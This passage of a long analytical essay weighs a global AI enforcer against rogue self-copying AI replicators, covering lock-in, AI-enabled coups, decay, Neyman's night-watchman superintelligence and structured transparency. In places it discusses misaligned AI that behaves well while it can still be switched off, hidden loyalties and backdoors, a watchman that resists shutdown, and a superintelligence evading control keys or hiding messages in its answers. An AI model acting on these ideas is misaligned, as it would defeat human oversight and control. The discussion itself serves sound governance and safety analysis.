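Caplan worries less about surveillance than about technology that could identify secret sceptics in the ruling party or keep a leader alive indefinitely. The Soviet regime after Stalin kept a nation in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, so he argues that better monitoring would add little. The threat to such a regime comes from the secret sceptics. By this reasoning, a way to guarantee loyal successors might make a tyranny permanent, but a network that searched computers for AI replicators would not do so by itself.

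Advanced AI could provide one. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could make some institutions last for an extremely long time. Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a set of rules or rulers, that becomes practically impossible to change. Their argument has three parts:

- Computers can store a detailed record of an institution's goals in many places and repair copying errors, so the goals need not fade or change as traditions do.
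- AGI systems could carry out those goals and check one another's decisions against the record, so the institution would not depend on each generation agreeing with the last.
- If most of the world's economic and military power backed the institution, nobody on Earth could overthrow it.

They conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, assuming people can build AGIs that reliably pursue the chosen goals. Assadi adds that if an AGI's goals did drift, it might be possible to restore an earlier version.

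Lock-in could make an enforcer, good or bad, indefinitely reliable, which no human institution has ever been. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better...?*, thinks that AGI-enforced institutions and a worldwide concentration of power are fairly likely to become possible within our lifetimes. He is not very confident that they will happen, but thinks they are likely enough to be worth trying to steer.

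An enforcer could also do lasting harm without being cruel. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson imagines a futarchy whose goals are to survive as long as possible and please its residents. Futarchy is a form of government he proposed, in which citizens choose measurable goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. Such a government might be very good at preventing rivals from arising while humanity dwindled comfortably to extinction. Hanson expects world governments of the kinds we know to be too incompetent to last long. A more competent one would be harder to get rid of if its goals were wrong.

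### Who would control the enforcer?

Anyone who wanted to rule the world would have an obvious reason to seize control of a single enforcer. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. In the past, anyone attempting a coup needed many people to cooperate, and those people could refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. AI systems that can do the work of soldiers and officials remove the need for their cooperation.

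Suppose a coup needs 50 officers, and each has a 95% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 8%. If AI does most of the work and only two people have to obey, the chance is 90%. Real officers watch one another, so 8% is probably too low, but the difference would remain large.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state or a company's chief executive could openly order AI systems to be loyal to them instead of to the law. Someone could secretly build loyalty to themselves into an AI that is later deployed throughout the army. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or weapons design. A global enforcer is vulnerable to all three, especially the last, because it has to be stronger than everyone else.

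Someone who captured the enforcer might not stay in charge. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that a person attempting such a coup has to trust the AI, because most people would oppose the plan and so could not help supervise the AI. If the AI were misaligned, meaning it had goals its makers did not intend, it could then take power for itself.

The enforcer might be a misaligned AI from the start. Testing can reduce this risk, but an AI with bad goals has a reason to behave well for as long as people can still switch it off. No test can fully reproduce the situation it will be in once nobody can resist it. OpenAI took days to notice that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but it could still stop them. If a global enforcer attacked, people could not stop it even after they noticed.

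A supporter could reply that people would build an AI enforcer only once they knew how to make AI trustworthy. But if they could do that reliably, fewer agents would escape by accident, and the enforcer would have less to do, mainly stopping replicators that people released on purpose. The enforcer is therefore most useful when careful developers can make AI safe but many other people can't or don't want to.

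### Decay and shared mistakes

An enforcer could fail without anybody capturing it. In *Will World Government Rot?* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson asks whether a world government would be more like a biosphere, which accumulates improvements, or like the organisms in it, which age and die. Large software systems become so tangled that their owners discard them and start again. Legal systems grow more complex and harder to change, older companies grow more slowly, and empires fall. Industries keep innovating when many firms compete, but innovate much less when only a few do.

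Simulations of past empires also suggest that being too strong to invade doesn't keep a state from collapsing. In *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, a model of farming states in Europe, Asia and Africa, the first states collapsed after around 500 years and later ones after only about 200. Very large states did not last proportionally longer. Rivals could seldom invade them, but the largest empires all collapsed from internal causes. The mathematical model in *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) predicts that a state is least stable when its leaders are at the height of their power, because accumulated political inequality can turn a little dissatisfaction into sudden collapse. Both papers model human politics, so they are weak evidence about an enforcer run by AI.

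If a world enforcer collapsed, any tyranny it had imposed would end, but the world would also lose its protection against replicators, perhaps after other countries had forgotten how to hunt them. Suppose an enforcer eliminated the danger for 200 years and then collapsed harmlessly, leaving a 0.1% risk each year that replicators would destroy civilisation. Civilisation would have a 45% chance of lasting 1,000 years, compared with 37% if the enforcer had never existed and that risk had applied throughout.

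Slow decay might be worse than collapse, because a failing enforcer could keep forbidding others to police replicators while missing more and more itself. Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to assume that a singleton would be rigid, inefficient or always expanding its powers. A superintelligent machine need not behave like a large bureaucracy, but relying on one would replace the danger of decay with the danger of misalignment.

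Hanson also worries that a single authority could destroy everyone with one bad decision. In *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, on Overcoming Bias, he compares it to a person whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when it turns suicidal. To live 83 years, that person must go 1,000 months in a row without such a mood. A world government would face the same problem, whereas in a divided world other powers would replace one that destroyed itself.

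One reader objected that governments have protection against passing moods, since a bad majority usually has to last for several years before it can act. If a dangerous majority has a 1% chance of forming each year, and then has to survive three more years with a 50% chance of surviving each one, the risk falls from 1% to about 0.125% a year. That is still a little above the replicator hazard in the earlier examples.

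The same reader's stronger point was that the United States and Russia could already destroy everyone else along with themselves. Nine nuclear powers are about nine times as likely to end civilisation as one equally careful power. Hanson's argument works for mistakes that harm only the country that makes them, but a lineage that escapes because one country was careless can spread to all the others. A divided world therefore has more chances to make that mistake.

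### The enforcer's own hazard

One calculation can include all these dangers along with the danger from replicators. Suppose replicators pose a 0.1% yearly risk of irreparable catastrophe, and a single enforcer would eliminate that risk but have a 0.05% yearly chance of turning irreversibly bad. The last column of the table adds a 10% chance that the attempt to set up the enforcer ends in disaster.

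| Period | No enforcer | Enforcer with a 0.05% yearly risk | The same, with a 10% risk during set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| 1,000 years | 37% | 61% | 55% |
| 10,000 years | 0.005% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The enforcer raises the chance of a good outcome after 1,000 years from 37% to 61%, but after 10,000 years both chances are close to zero. It doubles the average time before a catastrophe from 1,000 years to 2,000. Anyone who rejects treaties because they leave a small yearly risk must therefore reject this enforcer too. For the enforcer to be reliable indefinitely, its own risk would have to keep falling.

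The 0.05% is an illustration, but Caplan's guess gives a similar figure. If the number of countries fell to one about 500 years from now, a 25% chance of lasting totalitarianism over the remaining 500 years would work out to about 0.06% a year. The guess excludes misaligned AI, which he wasn't considering.

The set-up risk includes war. Bostrom warns that trying to create a singleton by force could be costly if others still had significant power, but that trying to prevent one could be costly too. A rival that expects to become permanently powerless has a reason to attack before the enforcer is ready. The enforcer in the table would take about 210 years to make up for the danger of creating it if the set-up risk were 10%, and about 575 years if it were 25%.

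The comparison also depends on how the replicator hazard would change without the enforcer. If better defences halved it every 50 years, civilisation would have a 93% chance of surviving for ever. An enforcer whose own hazard started at 0.05% and halved just as fast would raise this to 96%, so it would be the worse choice if its set-up risk were above about 4%.

Supporters of a singleton can make assumptions more favourable to it, such as that it would also prevent wars and other disasters. If these added another 0.1% to the annual risk without an enforcer, the chance of lasting 1,000 years would be 14% without one and 61% with one. Most of an AI enforcer's risk might also come at the beginning, since lock-in could prevent it from changing later. If an AI had a 10% chance of being bad from the start and posed no risk after that, civilisation would have a 90% chance of lasting for ever. After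 about 105 years, that would be better than the chance of surviving a constant 0.1% annual risk. This is the best case for a locked-in enforcer, but nobody knows how to guarantee that it wouldn't fail later.

The comparison so far treats permanent tyranny as no worse than extinction, but Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse. Suppose a good future is worth 1, extinction 0 and permanent tyranny −1. After 1,000 years, the expected value is 0.37 without an enforcer and 0.21 (0.61 − 0.39) with one. The enforcer gives the higher expected value only if tyranny is worth more than about −0.6. Someone who thinks a bad singleton would probably be stagnant but bearable should favour the enforcer more than the table implies, and someone who expects it to resemble Stalin's Russia should favour it less.

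### What competition could do without an enforcer

Without a single enforcer, competition could permanently and drastically curtail what humanity could become, even if no lineage ever caused a sudden catastrophe. Assadi calls this value erosion. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land, so there were more of them and they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer. Jared Diamond called this the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi answers that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

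Competition can have lasting effects by producing an arrangement that no one can leave without losing too much, or by changing what people and AIs want, so that they would no longer choose the original goals even if competition stopped.

Modern countries seem to escape this competitive pressure, but Assadi suspects that their freedom is temporary. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and they would probably be richer if they didn't, and nobody has conquered them for it. Incomes are now far above what people need to survive, but if economic growth reaches a limit, population growth could bring them back down. Technology also changes so quickly that no way of life has time to displace the others before conditions change again. If progress slowed, one would have time to do so.

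*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a nearer version of the problem that requires no AI rebellion. Economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they depended on people. Companies needed workers and customers, states needed taxpayers and soldiers, and these people could strike, revolt or vote. As AI takes over these roles, that dependence weakens. A state that raises most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to respond to its citizens. It may then protect the companies, which can use their profits to influence politics and culture. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people would gradually lose influence and be unable to recover it.

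Carlsmith offers a reason for more hope by separating labour from the values that direct it. A parent can hire a security guard to protect a child, and the guard's strength serves the parent's values. In the same way, people who could not compete with AI as workers might still own it and decide what it does. For this to last, the laws that protect their ownership have to survive in a world that no longer needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues describe how those laws might stop serving them.

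This problem also weakens the check on totalitarianism that Caplan describes, in which free countries put pressure on totalitarian ones because they were richer and more inventive. If AI did most of the research and work, a totalitarian state might no longer fall behind when it closed its borders. Carlsmith similarly says that a century of success for liberal societies is a small sample of possible political systems. A multipolar world may therefore become worse at correcting tyranny while a single enforcer becomes easier to build.

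A single enforcer that dealt only with AI replicators would do little about gradual disempowerment, which legal AI systems could cause while working for legal owners. Preventing it would require giving the enforcer much wider powers over economies and governments, which would make a bad enforcer more dangerous. Because the enforcer would not depend on human workers and soldiers, it could also cause this disempowerment itself.

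### Enforcers that have to compete

Several independent enforcers would also be rivals. Suppose two equally powerful enforcers could each grow by 5% a year, but one polices replicators and so grows by only 4.5%. After 500 years, the other would be almost 11 times as powerful. Unless the others punished neglect early, whoever did the least enforcing would gradually come to dominate. Rivals could also neglect enforcement themselves to avoid falling behind.

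An enforcing state that feared an enemy's self-copying weapon might build its own as a deterrent, and each such programme would be another source from which a lineage could escape. Companies racing each other have a similar reason to shorten safety tests, which increases the number of escapes from each source. Bostrom adds that arms races are costly even if they never lead to war.

An agreement could prevent this, but only if someone kept checking for cheating. Dividing power among several enforcers prevents any one of them from becoming a tyrant, but it also gives each a reason to suspect the others. How well a multipolar world works depends on whether inspection can reduce that suspicion faster than new technology adds to it.

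### Would unrestrained competition be as bleak as people fear?

Carlsmith thinks the worst case, a world in which competition always favours locust-like agents, may have more value than many people imagine. They see it as worthless because competition would eliminate consciousness and joy as wasteful. But to win, such agents would still have to build spacecraft, solve new problems and keep learning, so they would not be mindless.

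Some things we value might survive because they are useful, or because they come with intelligence whether or not anybody wants them. Carlsmith thinks it an open question whether any intelligent agent that can model itself and reflect on its own thoughts is conscious. If so, even a ruthless world would contain a lot of conscious experience. He is less sure that pleasure would survive. Agents might cooperate because it benefits them, but that wouldn't make them kind to the weak. He also doubts that useful things are automatically beautiful, since missiles aren't especially beautiful.

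A competitive world might at least be varied. Which competitor is stronger can depend on the setting, as in Carlsmith's example of a shark that beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. If no strategy beats all the others, many could survive and keep changing, as species do. Carlsmith compares the result to nature, and people already disagree about how good nature is. Such a world would also contain wars, and perhaps a great deal of suffering.

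He still wouldn't risk such a world, because he finds it plausible that it would be very bad. But the control needed to prevent it could leave the world stagnant and uniform, with rulers who crush anything new before it grows strong enough to threaten them. He is also unsure whether anyone could suppress competition permanently, since selection happens inside institutions as well as between them.

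AI replicators could be the worst form of competition. Small models spreading over neglected devices might have little inner life and nothing we would recognise as a culture. Carlsmith's hopeful points depend on competition favouring intelligence, but it may not if the copies that need the fewest resources spread fastest. He concedes that something like a virus could win without being clever, although he expects intelligence to help once there are capable opponents.

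### Which mistakes could people correct?

The dangers differ in how fast they would arrive, how much warning people would get and whether anyone could undo them. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Danger | Speed | Warning | Chance of undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small group captures the enforcer | Days or weeks | Little, if it has built in a secret loyalty | Poor, unless the group splits or its successors reform |
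| The AI enforcer is misaligned | Unknown | Tests beforehand, which may miss it | Close to none |
| The enforcer decays | Decades or centuries | A growing number of missed lineages | Fair, if others keep the skills to replace it |
| A lineage causes a catastrophe that nobody could stop | Hours to months | Earlier, smaller escapes | None, by definition |
| An arms race ends in war | Hours or days | International crises | Partial, if civilisation survives |
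| Competition erodes human values or influence | Decades or longer | Plenty, though people may disagree about its meaning | Lower the longer it continues |

Value erosion would give people decades to notice it, but that time makes it easier to correct only if somebody can act on the warning. No country could stop it alone without falling behind the others. A single enforcer could act at once on any warning except one about itself.

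People may also be unable to get rid of a single enforcer once they have built one, but they can still build one later if they wait. This favours waiting, as long as waiting is not too dangerous and people use the time well.

Suppose an enforcer built today would have a 25% chance of turning out permanently bad, and 50 years of research would halve that chance. For simplicity, suppose also that a good enforcer would stay safe forever. Building it today gives a 75% chance of a good future. Waiting gives 83% if the yearly risk from replicators in the meantime is 0.1%, but only 53% if it is 1%. The two choices are equally good at a risk of about 0.3% a year.

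The calculation assumes that building an enforcer will still be possible in 50 years. Herd would doubt this, because he expects the number of people who own powerful AI to grow, and each of them could resist. The people in charge might also have changed by then and no longer want the future the enforcer was meant to protect. But if defences improve during those 50 years, the enforcer might no longer be necessary.

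## Can a global enforcer be kept narrow, divided or temporary?

A few authors accept that something must be able to enforce rules worldwide and look for ways to make that power less dangerous. They would give an AI enforcer a short list of duties, split its powers among several systems, or make it step down after a time. None of them focuses on AI replicators, and their plans range from stopping invasions to settling other galaxies. A design that is narrow for those purposes may not stay narrow if it has to hunt small programs on other people's computers.

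### An enforcer that retires

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) made an early proposal for a temporary enforcer in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* He worried about the Singularity, the point at which AI begins to transform the world faster than people can follow. He thought it impractical to stop technology, and believed that nobody knew how to make a vastly superhuman AI reliably friendly. So he suggested building an "AI nanny", about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes, to keep the planet under control while researchers worked on that problem. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world and command a huge number of robots.

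Goertzel would limit the nanny through goals that its makers program into it. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, raising its own intelligence quickly, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its instructions. Within 200 years, a number he calls somewhat arbitrary, it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI. In his 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he also considers a nanny that would prevent the Singularity permanently.

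A time limit reduces the risk that the enforcer itself turns bad. At the 0.05% yearly chance of an irreversible turn used earlier, that risk is 9.5% over 200 years and more than 99% over 10,000. But the limit helps only if the enforcer is still good when its term ends, because a corrupted one wouldn't step down. Goertzel's nanny would also hand control of the world to something stronger than itself rather than back to people, so a permanent enforcer could follow the temporary one.

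The nanny's duties are also broad. They include abolishing disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and preventing any technology that would threaten its ability to carry out the others. That last duty could cover almost any powerful invention.

Critics asked Goertzel why such a machine wouldn't make itself a dictator. He answered that power corrupts people because of human psychology, and that an AI designed to pursue certain goals has no reason to swap them for selfish ones. He was thinking of systems with explicitly programmed goals, and conceded that the problem might be more serious in a poorly understood AI copied from the human brain. Today's models are closer to the second kind, since their goals are shaped by training rather than written directly.

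According to the encyclopedia entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon also objected that making a nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a friendly AI. If so, people couldn't use a nanny to gain time to solve those problems. Goertzel would ban the nanny from rapidly improving itself, which removes the problem of keeping its goals stable while it redesigns itself. The problem of stating those goals correctly remains, and he admits it has no perfect solution.

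### Neyman's night watchman

Eric Neyman, who works on AI alignment, took up the idea with a much shorter list of duties. Neyman (2025), in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, borrows the name from the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose "night-watchman state" protects people from violence and theft and does little else. Neyman imagines the United States and China racing towards ASI, with a real chance of war, at a time when researchers have basically worked out how to make AI trustworthy. The leading powers then build one ASI to keep the peace among them. Its main duties would be to:

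- stop countries from invading one another, and stop catastrophes such as genocide or large-scale bioterrorism;
- prevent anyone from building a comparably powerful ASI that might interfere with it;
- resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures agreed in advance;
- stop anyone from claiming large parts of space too early, and prevent other kinds of lock-in, such as AI-enforced dictatorship;
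- prevent extortion and other underhanded tactics in negotiations between countries.

National governments would still handle ordinary crime, including murder. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would warn it that the invasion could not succeed. If Russia went ahead, the watchman would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone.

Neyman wants as little surveillance as possible. Armies are easy to detect. Bioterrorism is harder, though he guesses it's "ultimately not that hard". AI replicators would be harder still, because a small one needs only a single GPU. His list would probably cover a lineage about to cause a catastrophe or grow into a rival ASI, but not one spreading quietly across television boxes. The watchman could leave such a lineage alone until it became dangerous, and perhaps act too late, or it could inspect every device able to run one.

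Some of his readers thought the list too long. One complained that the rules on space and negotiation were unnecessary and would put off governments that might accept a ban on rogue superintelligence. Another wanted to limit the watchman to self-replicating weapons. A watchman that only removed AI replicators would be narrower still, but it would also have to protect itself, and self-protection has no obvious limit because any state, company or rival AI strong enough to stop the watchman would threaten its work.

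An enforcer with only one duty would still have to interpret it. A reader asked what the watchman should do if China sent police officers to arrest people in Taiwan, or if a persecuted minority tried to secede. Replicators raise similar questions, since companies already let software start more copies of itself on rented servers when demand rises, and an agent might do this under a permission that its owner gave years ago and has forgotten. Neyman suggests that a panel of people could settle unclear cases, or that the ASI could work out what such a panel would decide. The second method is faster, but it lets the enforcer decide its own limits.

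### How would the great powers check it?

Neyman proposes that the major powers first agree on a written specification of the watchman's duties. They would then make its training transparent enough for each power to confirm that it followed the specification and had no backdoor, a hidden instruction that makes an AI obey whoever knows it. He isn't sure this is achievable, but thinks the world might get about halfway, with the powers mostly trusting the process.

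The treaty verification methods described earlier would help with part of this, because inspectors could rerun the declared training to check that nobody had swapped the model. But the model could still have a hidden loyalty if it came from training data that both sides had approved without noticing the problem. One commenter also doubts that training can produce an AI that only keeps watch, because experiments suggest that teaching a model one narrow behaviour can change its values more broadly. Governments would then be appointing an AI with political leanings they hadn't agreed to.

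Inspecting the watchman once would not be enough, because it has to keep growing more capable. It would either block training runs that might create a rival ASI or audit the new AI to make sure it would do nothing the watchman would want to prevent. To avoid capping everyone else's AI permanently, Neyman wants the watchman to improve itself, perhaps with money it earns in the world economy, so that the level of capability it regards as safe keeps rising. Its duties would stay the same, but if other AIs doubled in ability every year and it kept pace, after ten years it would be about 1,000 times as capable as the system the great powers had inspected.

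Neyman is optimistic about the text itself. He compares it to the US Constitution, whose framers compromised on the slave trade and on how many votes each state would get because they all wanted a union. He accepts that China might insist on an exception for Taiwan. But the compromises over slavery postponed a conflict that became a civil war. Under a night watchman, the losers of a bad compromise could not reopen it by force and might have no other way to do so.

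### If war is impossible, what happens when talks fail?

A commenter on Neyman's post pointed out a gap in the plan. States now bargain knowing that war is the last resort, and what each would gain by fighting affects what the others will concede. If the watchman makes war impossible, something else has to determine what happens when states can't agree.

Suppose two powers dispute a resource worth 100. The stronger would win a war 70% of the time, and each side would lose 20 by fighting. War is then worth 50 to the stronger power and 10 to the weaker. An agreement would avoid the combined loss of 40, and if they split that gain equally, the stronger power gets 70 and the weaker 30. Suppose instead that the watchman forbids war and leaves the resource unused until they agree. Both would get nothing without a deal, so an equal split gives each of them 50. The stronger power loses 20 by accepting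 the watchman, so it will refuse unless it values the added safety at more than 20.

The commenter thinks the fallback on Earth could be that everybody keeps what they have. Unclaimed resources in space have no such starting point, so the powers might have to settle who gets what before they agreed to the watchman. Neyman hoped to leave such questions to wiser people in the future.

A watchman that policed only AI replicators would avoid much of this difficulty, because states could still go to war over other things. It would change their bargaining positions only if they had planned to use replicators as weapons or to fight the watchman. But it would have to survive wars between its sponsors, any of which might try to capture or disable it.

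Another commenter asked why anyone needs an ASI for this when states could already promise to punish whoever breaks a rule, with nuclear weapons if necessary. The commenter thought states don't do so because they haven't decided what to commit to. This objection is weaker for replicators, because most governments would probably want to get rid of them. Governments lack a way to find replicators, and an AI might provide one without having irresistible force.

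### Who could switch it off?

Neyman would let the major powers amend the watchman's duties or retire it, but only by consensus. He thinks the rules should not name the United States and China, since either might be unimportant in 100 years. He compares naming them to an old treaty that still gave great power to the Vatican. He thinks the watchman would lock in very little, because it would only keep the peace while humanity decides the rest. Countries could form a world government under its protection, as long as nobody forced them to.

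Several readers were not reassured. One called a global body with a monopoly on violence "alarmingly close to global authoritarianism". Another doubted that an AI could be in charge of the world and still interfere as little as Neyman hopes.

The consensus rule gives them some reason to worry, because a single power that benefited from a fault could block the watchman's retirement. Requiring only three votes out of five would prevent this, but the same three could give the watchman new duties and turn it against the other two. Another option is to require three votes to remove a duty or switch the watchman off, and five to add a duty. The world would then be more likely to lose its protection by mistake, but less likely to have the watchman's powers expanded into tyranny.

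Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* goes further and recommends that major new institutions lapse unless their members renew them. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, models this on Intelsat, the US-led project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began under interim agreements, and this temporary start helped persuade other countries to join. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and those agreements took effect four years later.

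Renewal makes the voting rule more important. Suppose five powers vote every ten years on whether to keep an enforcer that works well, and each has an independent 90% chance of supporting it at each vote. If all five have to agree, the chance that it survives ten votes is about 0.5%. If three are enough, the chance is about 92%. Under either rule, a lapse would leave the world as exposed as if the enforcer had collapsed.

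Intelsat also had no means of defying its members, whereas a night watchman would be stronger than all of its founders and would retire only if it were willing to. The founders could keep some control by designing its computers to stop unless several countries kept signing authorisations with their keys, as in Buterin's proposal for an emergency pause on AI hardware. But a superintelligent watchman might find a way around the keys, and if it couldn't, anyone who stole or withheld enough of them could disable it.

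### Splitting the watchman

Neyman offers variants for a world in which countries don't trust a single system. One divides the work by subject, with separate AIs to guard against biological threats, block unsafe AI and mediate between governments. Each would have a narrower purpose, but they would not be equally powerful. The one that policed AI would need access to computers everywhere, including those running the other AIs, so it could probably disable the others.

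Another variant divides each decision, like the branches of the US government. One system would decide what to do, a second would check that the action was within the watchman's remit, and a third would carry it out. Because the third would control the weapons and the others could only refuse approval, the division limits the watchman only if the third cannot act without the other two. The builders could require cryptographic approval from all three for every action. This would slow the watchman down, though the delay might be only seconds when deleting a known replicator.

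If the powers can't agree on a common system, the United States and China could each build a watchman. China's might oversee the United States and its allies while the American one oversaw everyone else. Each side would then be inspected by its rival's watchman, which would have a strong incentive to look hard. Neyman leaves open what happens if the watchmen disagree, for example if the American one tries to stop an invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese one tries to stop it from interfering. Such a clash is less likely over replicators, unless one side saw a lineage as a useful weapon.

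The two watchmen would also have to stay about equally strong. One reader imagines a similar council of great powers as a "wary mexican-standoff". Every member would be tempted to slip away and build something decisive, so the council would have to watch its own founders constantly. The reader doesn't expect this to be stable in the long term but thinks it could lead to something that is.

Another commenter would rather give several watchmen separate territories and let people choose which to live under. The commenter sees the possibility of lax territories as an advantage because it prevents a global tyranny. This arrangement works for rules whose effects stay local, but a replicator lineage tolerated in one lax territory would spread to all the others unless they had strong defences.

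Neyman also considers a watchman that relies on diplomacy because countries won't give it enough force. It might warn governments of lineages and help them agree on what to do. It would then be a very good adviser to the shared enforcement described earlier, and would still depend on governments being willing to act.

### A watchman on every space probe

The most ambitious version concerns settlements around other stars. It grew out of *AI 2040*, a scenario by the non-profit research group AI Futures Project that recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release in July. A supplement on space suggested in passing that every probe sent to settle another star might have to carry a night-watchman superintelligence to stop the colony from seizing what belonged to others. The following month, Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026)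 developed this into a full proposal.

One argument starts from the premise that nobody can punish wrongdoing across cosmic distances. If one civilisation conquered a galaxy, neighbouring galaxies might not hear of it for millions of years, and each would prefer to strengthen its own defences and leave the punishment to others. Forethought cites the observation that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. A message to the nearest star takes more than four years.

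Defences strong enough to protect each star system from conquest would also stop others from intervening in a dangerous one. Forethought lists three harms that a single system could do to the rest or to its own inhabitants. It could race to grab resources and waste much of them on speed, as Carlsmith's locusts would. It might destroy everything around it, for instance by triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space that would spread at the speed of light. Forethought cites an estimate of about 25% for the chance that triggering vacuum decay on purpose is physically possible. Or it could create suffering on an astronomical scale behind defences that no outsider could break.

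With enough star systems, even a very small chance of disaster in each makes a disaster somewhere nearly certain. Forethought therefore wants the expected number of failures, across all systems and all future time, to be far below one. Keeping it at 0.1 across a million systems would require each system to have at most a one-in-ten-million chance of ever failing.

Under the proposal, the watchman would travel with the probe and keep a decisive advantage over the colony the probe founded. It would monitor heavy industry and new ASIs, audit how people used computing power, and let no probe leave without a copy of the watchman aboard. Legitimate authorities would give it new rules, for example after a vote or the discovery of a new way to destroy the universe. People could also ask it to enforce contracts with distant partners. It might even collect taxes, which would make its remit much less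 narrow.

This regime would use authorised self-copying machines to suppress unauthorised ones. The authorised machines wouldn't be AI replicators as defined here, because they would have permission to copy themselves, but each copy could pass on a flaw to the next. Forethought relies on backups, error correction and mathematically proven software to prevent that.

The argument for local enforcement also applies on Earth, where the problem is speed instead of distance. A lineage that copies itself within an hour can spread faster than a council that takes a day to meet can respond. The equivalent of a watchman on every probe would be a monitor inside every computer able to run a replicator, with authority to stop it. Forethought hopes its watchmen would need to observe only large industrial facilities, since building a probe that travels near the speed of light probably takes heavy industry.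 AI replicators don't need heavy industry, so the same design would be much more intrusive on Earth than in space.

The watchmen could switch themselves off once people had settled every reachable star and the expansion of the universe had carried the galaxies too far apart for a disaster in one to affect another. Most lives might be lived after that point, so only a small fraction of all lives would be under surveillance, although nobody could prevent cruelty inside a galaxy after the shutdown. This is a better stopping condition than Goertzel's 200 years because it depends on the danger having passed. Computers on one planet will not drift out of contact, so a watchman on Earth would need another condition, such as defences good enough that a missed lineage of replicators could do no irreparable harm.

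### How narrow is a short list of rules?

Forethought admits that its proposal is a lock-in. A code that is too broad and too hard to change could end moral and social progress, while dangerous people would be able to find loopholes in a code that is too minimal or rewrite one that is too easy to change. Forethought wants people to settle the code only after long reflection, and to delay leaving the solar system until then if necessary. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum version, *A nightwatchman on every probe*, suggests increasing people's resources tenfold at a time and studying what goes wrong at each step. An enforcer could similarly be tested in a few countries first, which would reveal incompetence but might miss hidden disloyalty.

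Even a short list of rules can have large effects. The rules in the AI 2040 supplement include protecting property, which *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* argues could preserve the distribution of wealth at the moment AGI arrives. Under the supplement's plan, as this critic describes it, people would receive claims to space resources and could sell them after a waiting period. The rich could then buy other people's galaxies and keep them for ever, with the enforcer guaranteeing their ownership. The critic would forbid such sales or hand out most of the resources later. The supplement considers releasing 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium.

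Its bans on slavery and torture are also hard to define precisely. A commenter on *AI 2040* points out that the supplement expects advanced ASI will have to work out their exact limits. One author replied that people should mostly leave such questions to AIs by then, but conceded that making AIs philosophically competent enough may be very difficult. When nobody can define a rule precisely, the enforcer decides what it means. A rule to remove every program that copies itself without permission is easier to define than a ban on torture, which is a point in favour of an enforcer that deals only with replicators.

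### Learning one permitted fact

Forethought would not trust any present government with this much surveillance, because a system built to find terrorists can also find dissidents. It expects that people will eventually be able to build provably secure AI with a precisely specified remit. Without strong guarantees that the enforcer would apply only the narrow code, Forethought says, "we would probably oppose it".

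Structured transparency means arranging an inspection so that the inspector learns one permitted fact and nothing else. A metal detector is a crude example, since it reveals that someone is carrying metal without showing the contents of their bag. One of Neyman's commenters describes a version that uses AI. Human investigators can't forget what they saw while looking for a bioweapon, but an AI investigator could search a laboratory, report only on bioweapons, and then have its memory wiped. For replicators, the AI would search a computer and report only whether it had found one.

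Narrow inspection works best when the question is exact. A program can compare the files on a device with a list of known replicators and report whether any match, without analyzing what the other files do. But replicator lineages change, and an altered copy won't match the list. To catch it, the inspector has to judge whether an unfamiliar program is dangerous, which requires looking at much more and sometimes guessing.

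An inspector that has to guess which devices contain replicators will raise false alarms. Suppose it searches a billion devices, of which 10,000 contain a replicator. It detects 99% of those and wrongly flags one clean device in 1,000. It will then flag about 9,900 devices with replicators and about a million without, so 99% of its alarms will be false. If every alarm leads to a full search, about a million innocent people will lose their privacy in each round. The inspector could instead delete suspicious programs automatically, but then about a million people would lose software they were entitled to run.

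A single yes-or-no answer reveals little, but the answers to 20 well-chosen questions can pick out one person among a million. Anyone who can change the questions can also turn a search for replicators into a search for dissidents without changing the rest of the system. The guarantee therefore has to cover who may change the questions, how often, and whether the public can see them.

Several parts of this remain unproven:

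- Nobody has shown that an AI's judgement about unfamiliar programs can be both reliable and confined to one subject.
- A yes-or-no answer can carry a hidden message, for example in its timing, if the inspector's maker wanted it to.
- The owner has to trust that the inspector really erased its memory, and the enforcer has to trust that the owner didn't tamper with the inspector.
- A mathematical proof that the software is secure doesn't restrain the people who change its instructions.

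A second commenter replied that people would have good reason to disbelieve a promise to search only for bioweapons. Even if the promise were true at first, officials would be tempted to use the searches for other purposes once they had a precedent. Structured transparency might make that harder to do in secret, but an enforcer that nobody could resist could still do it openly, because structured transparency limits what the enforcer learns but not its force.

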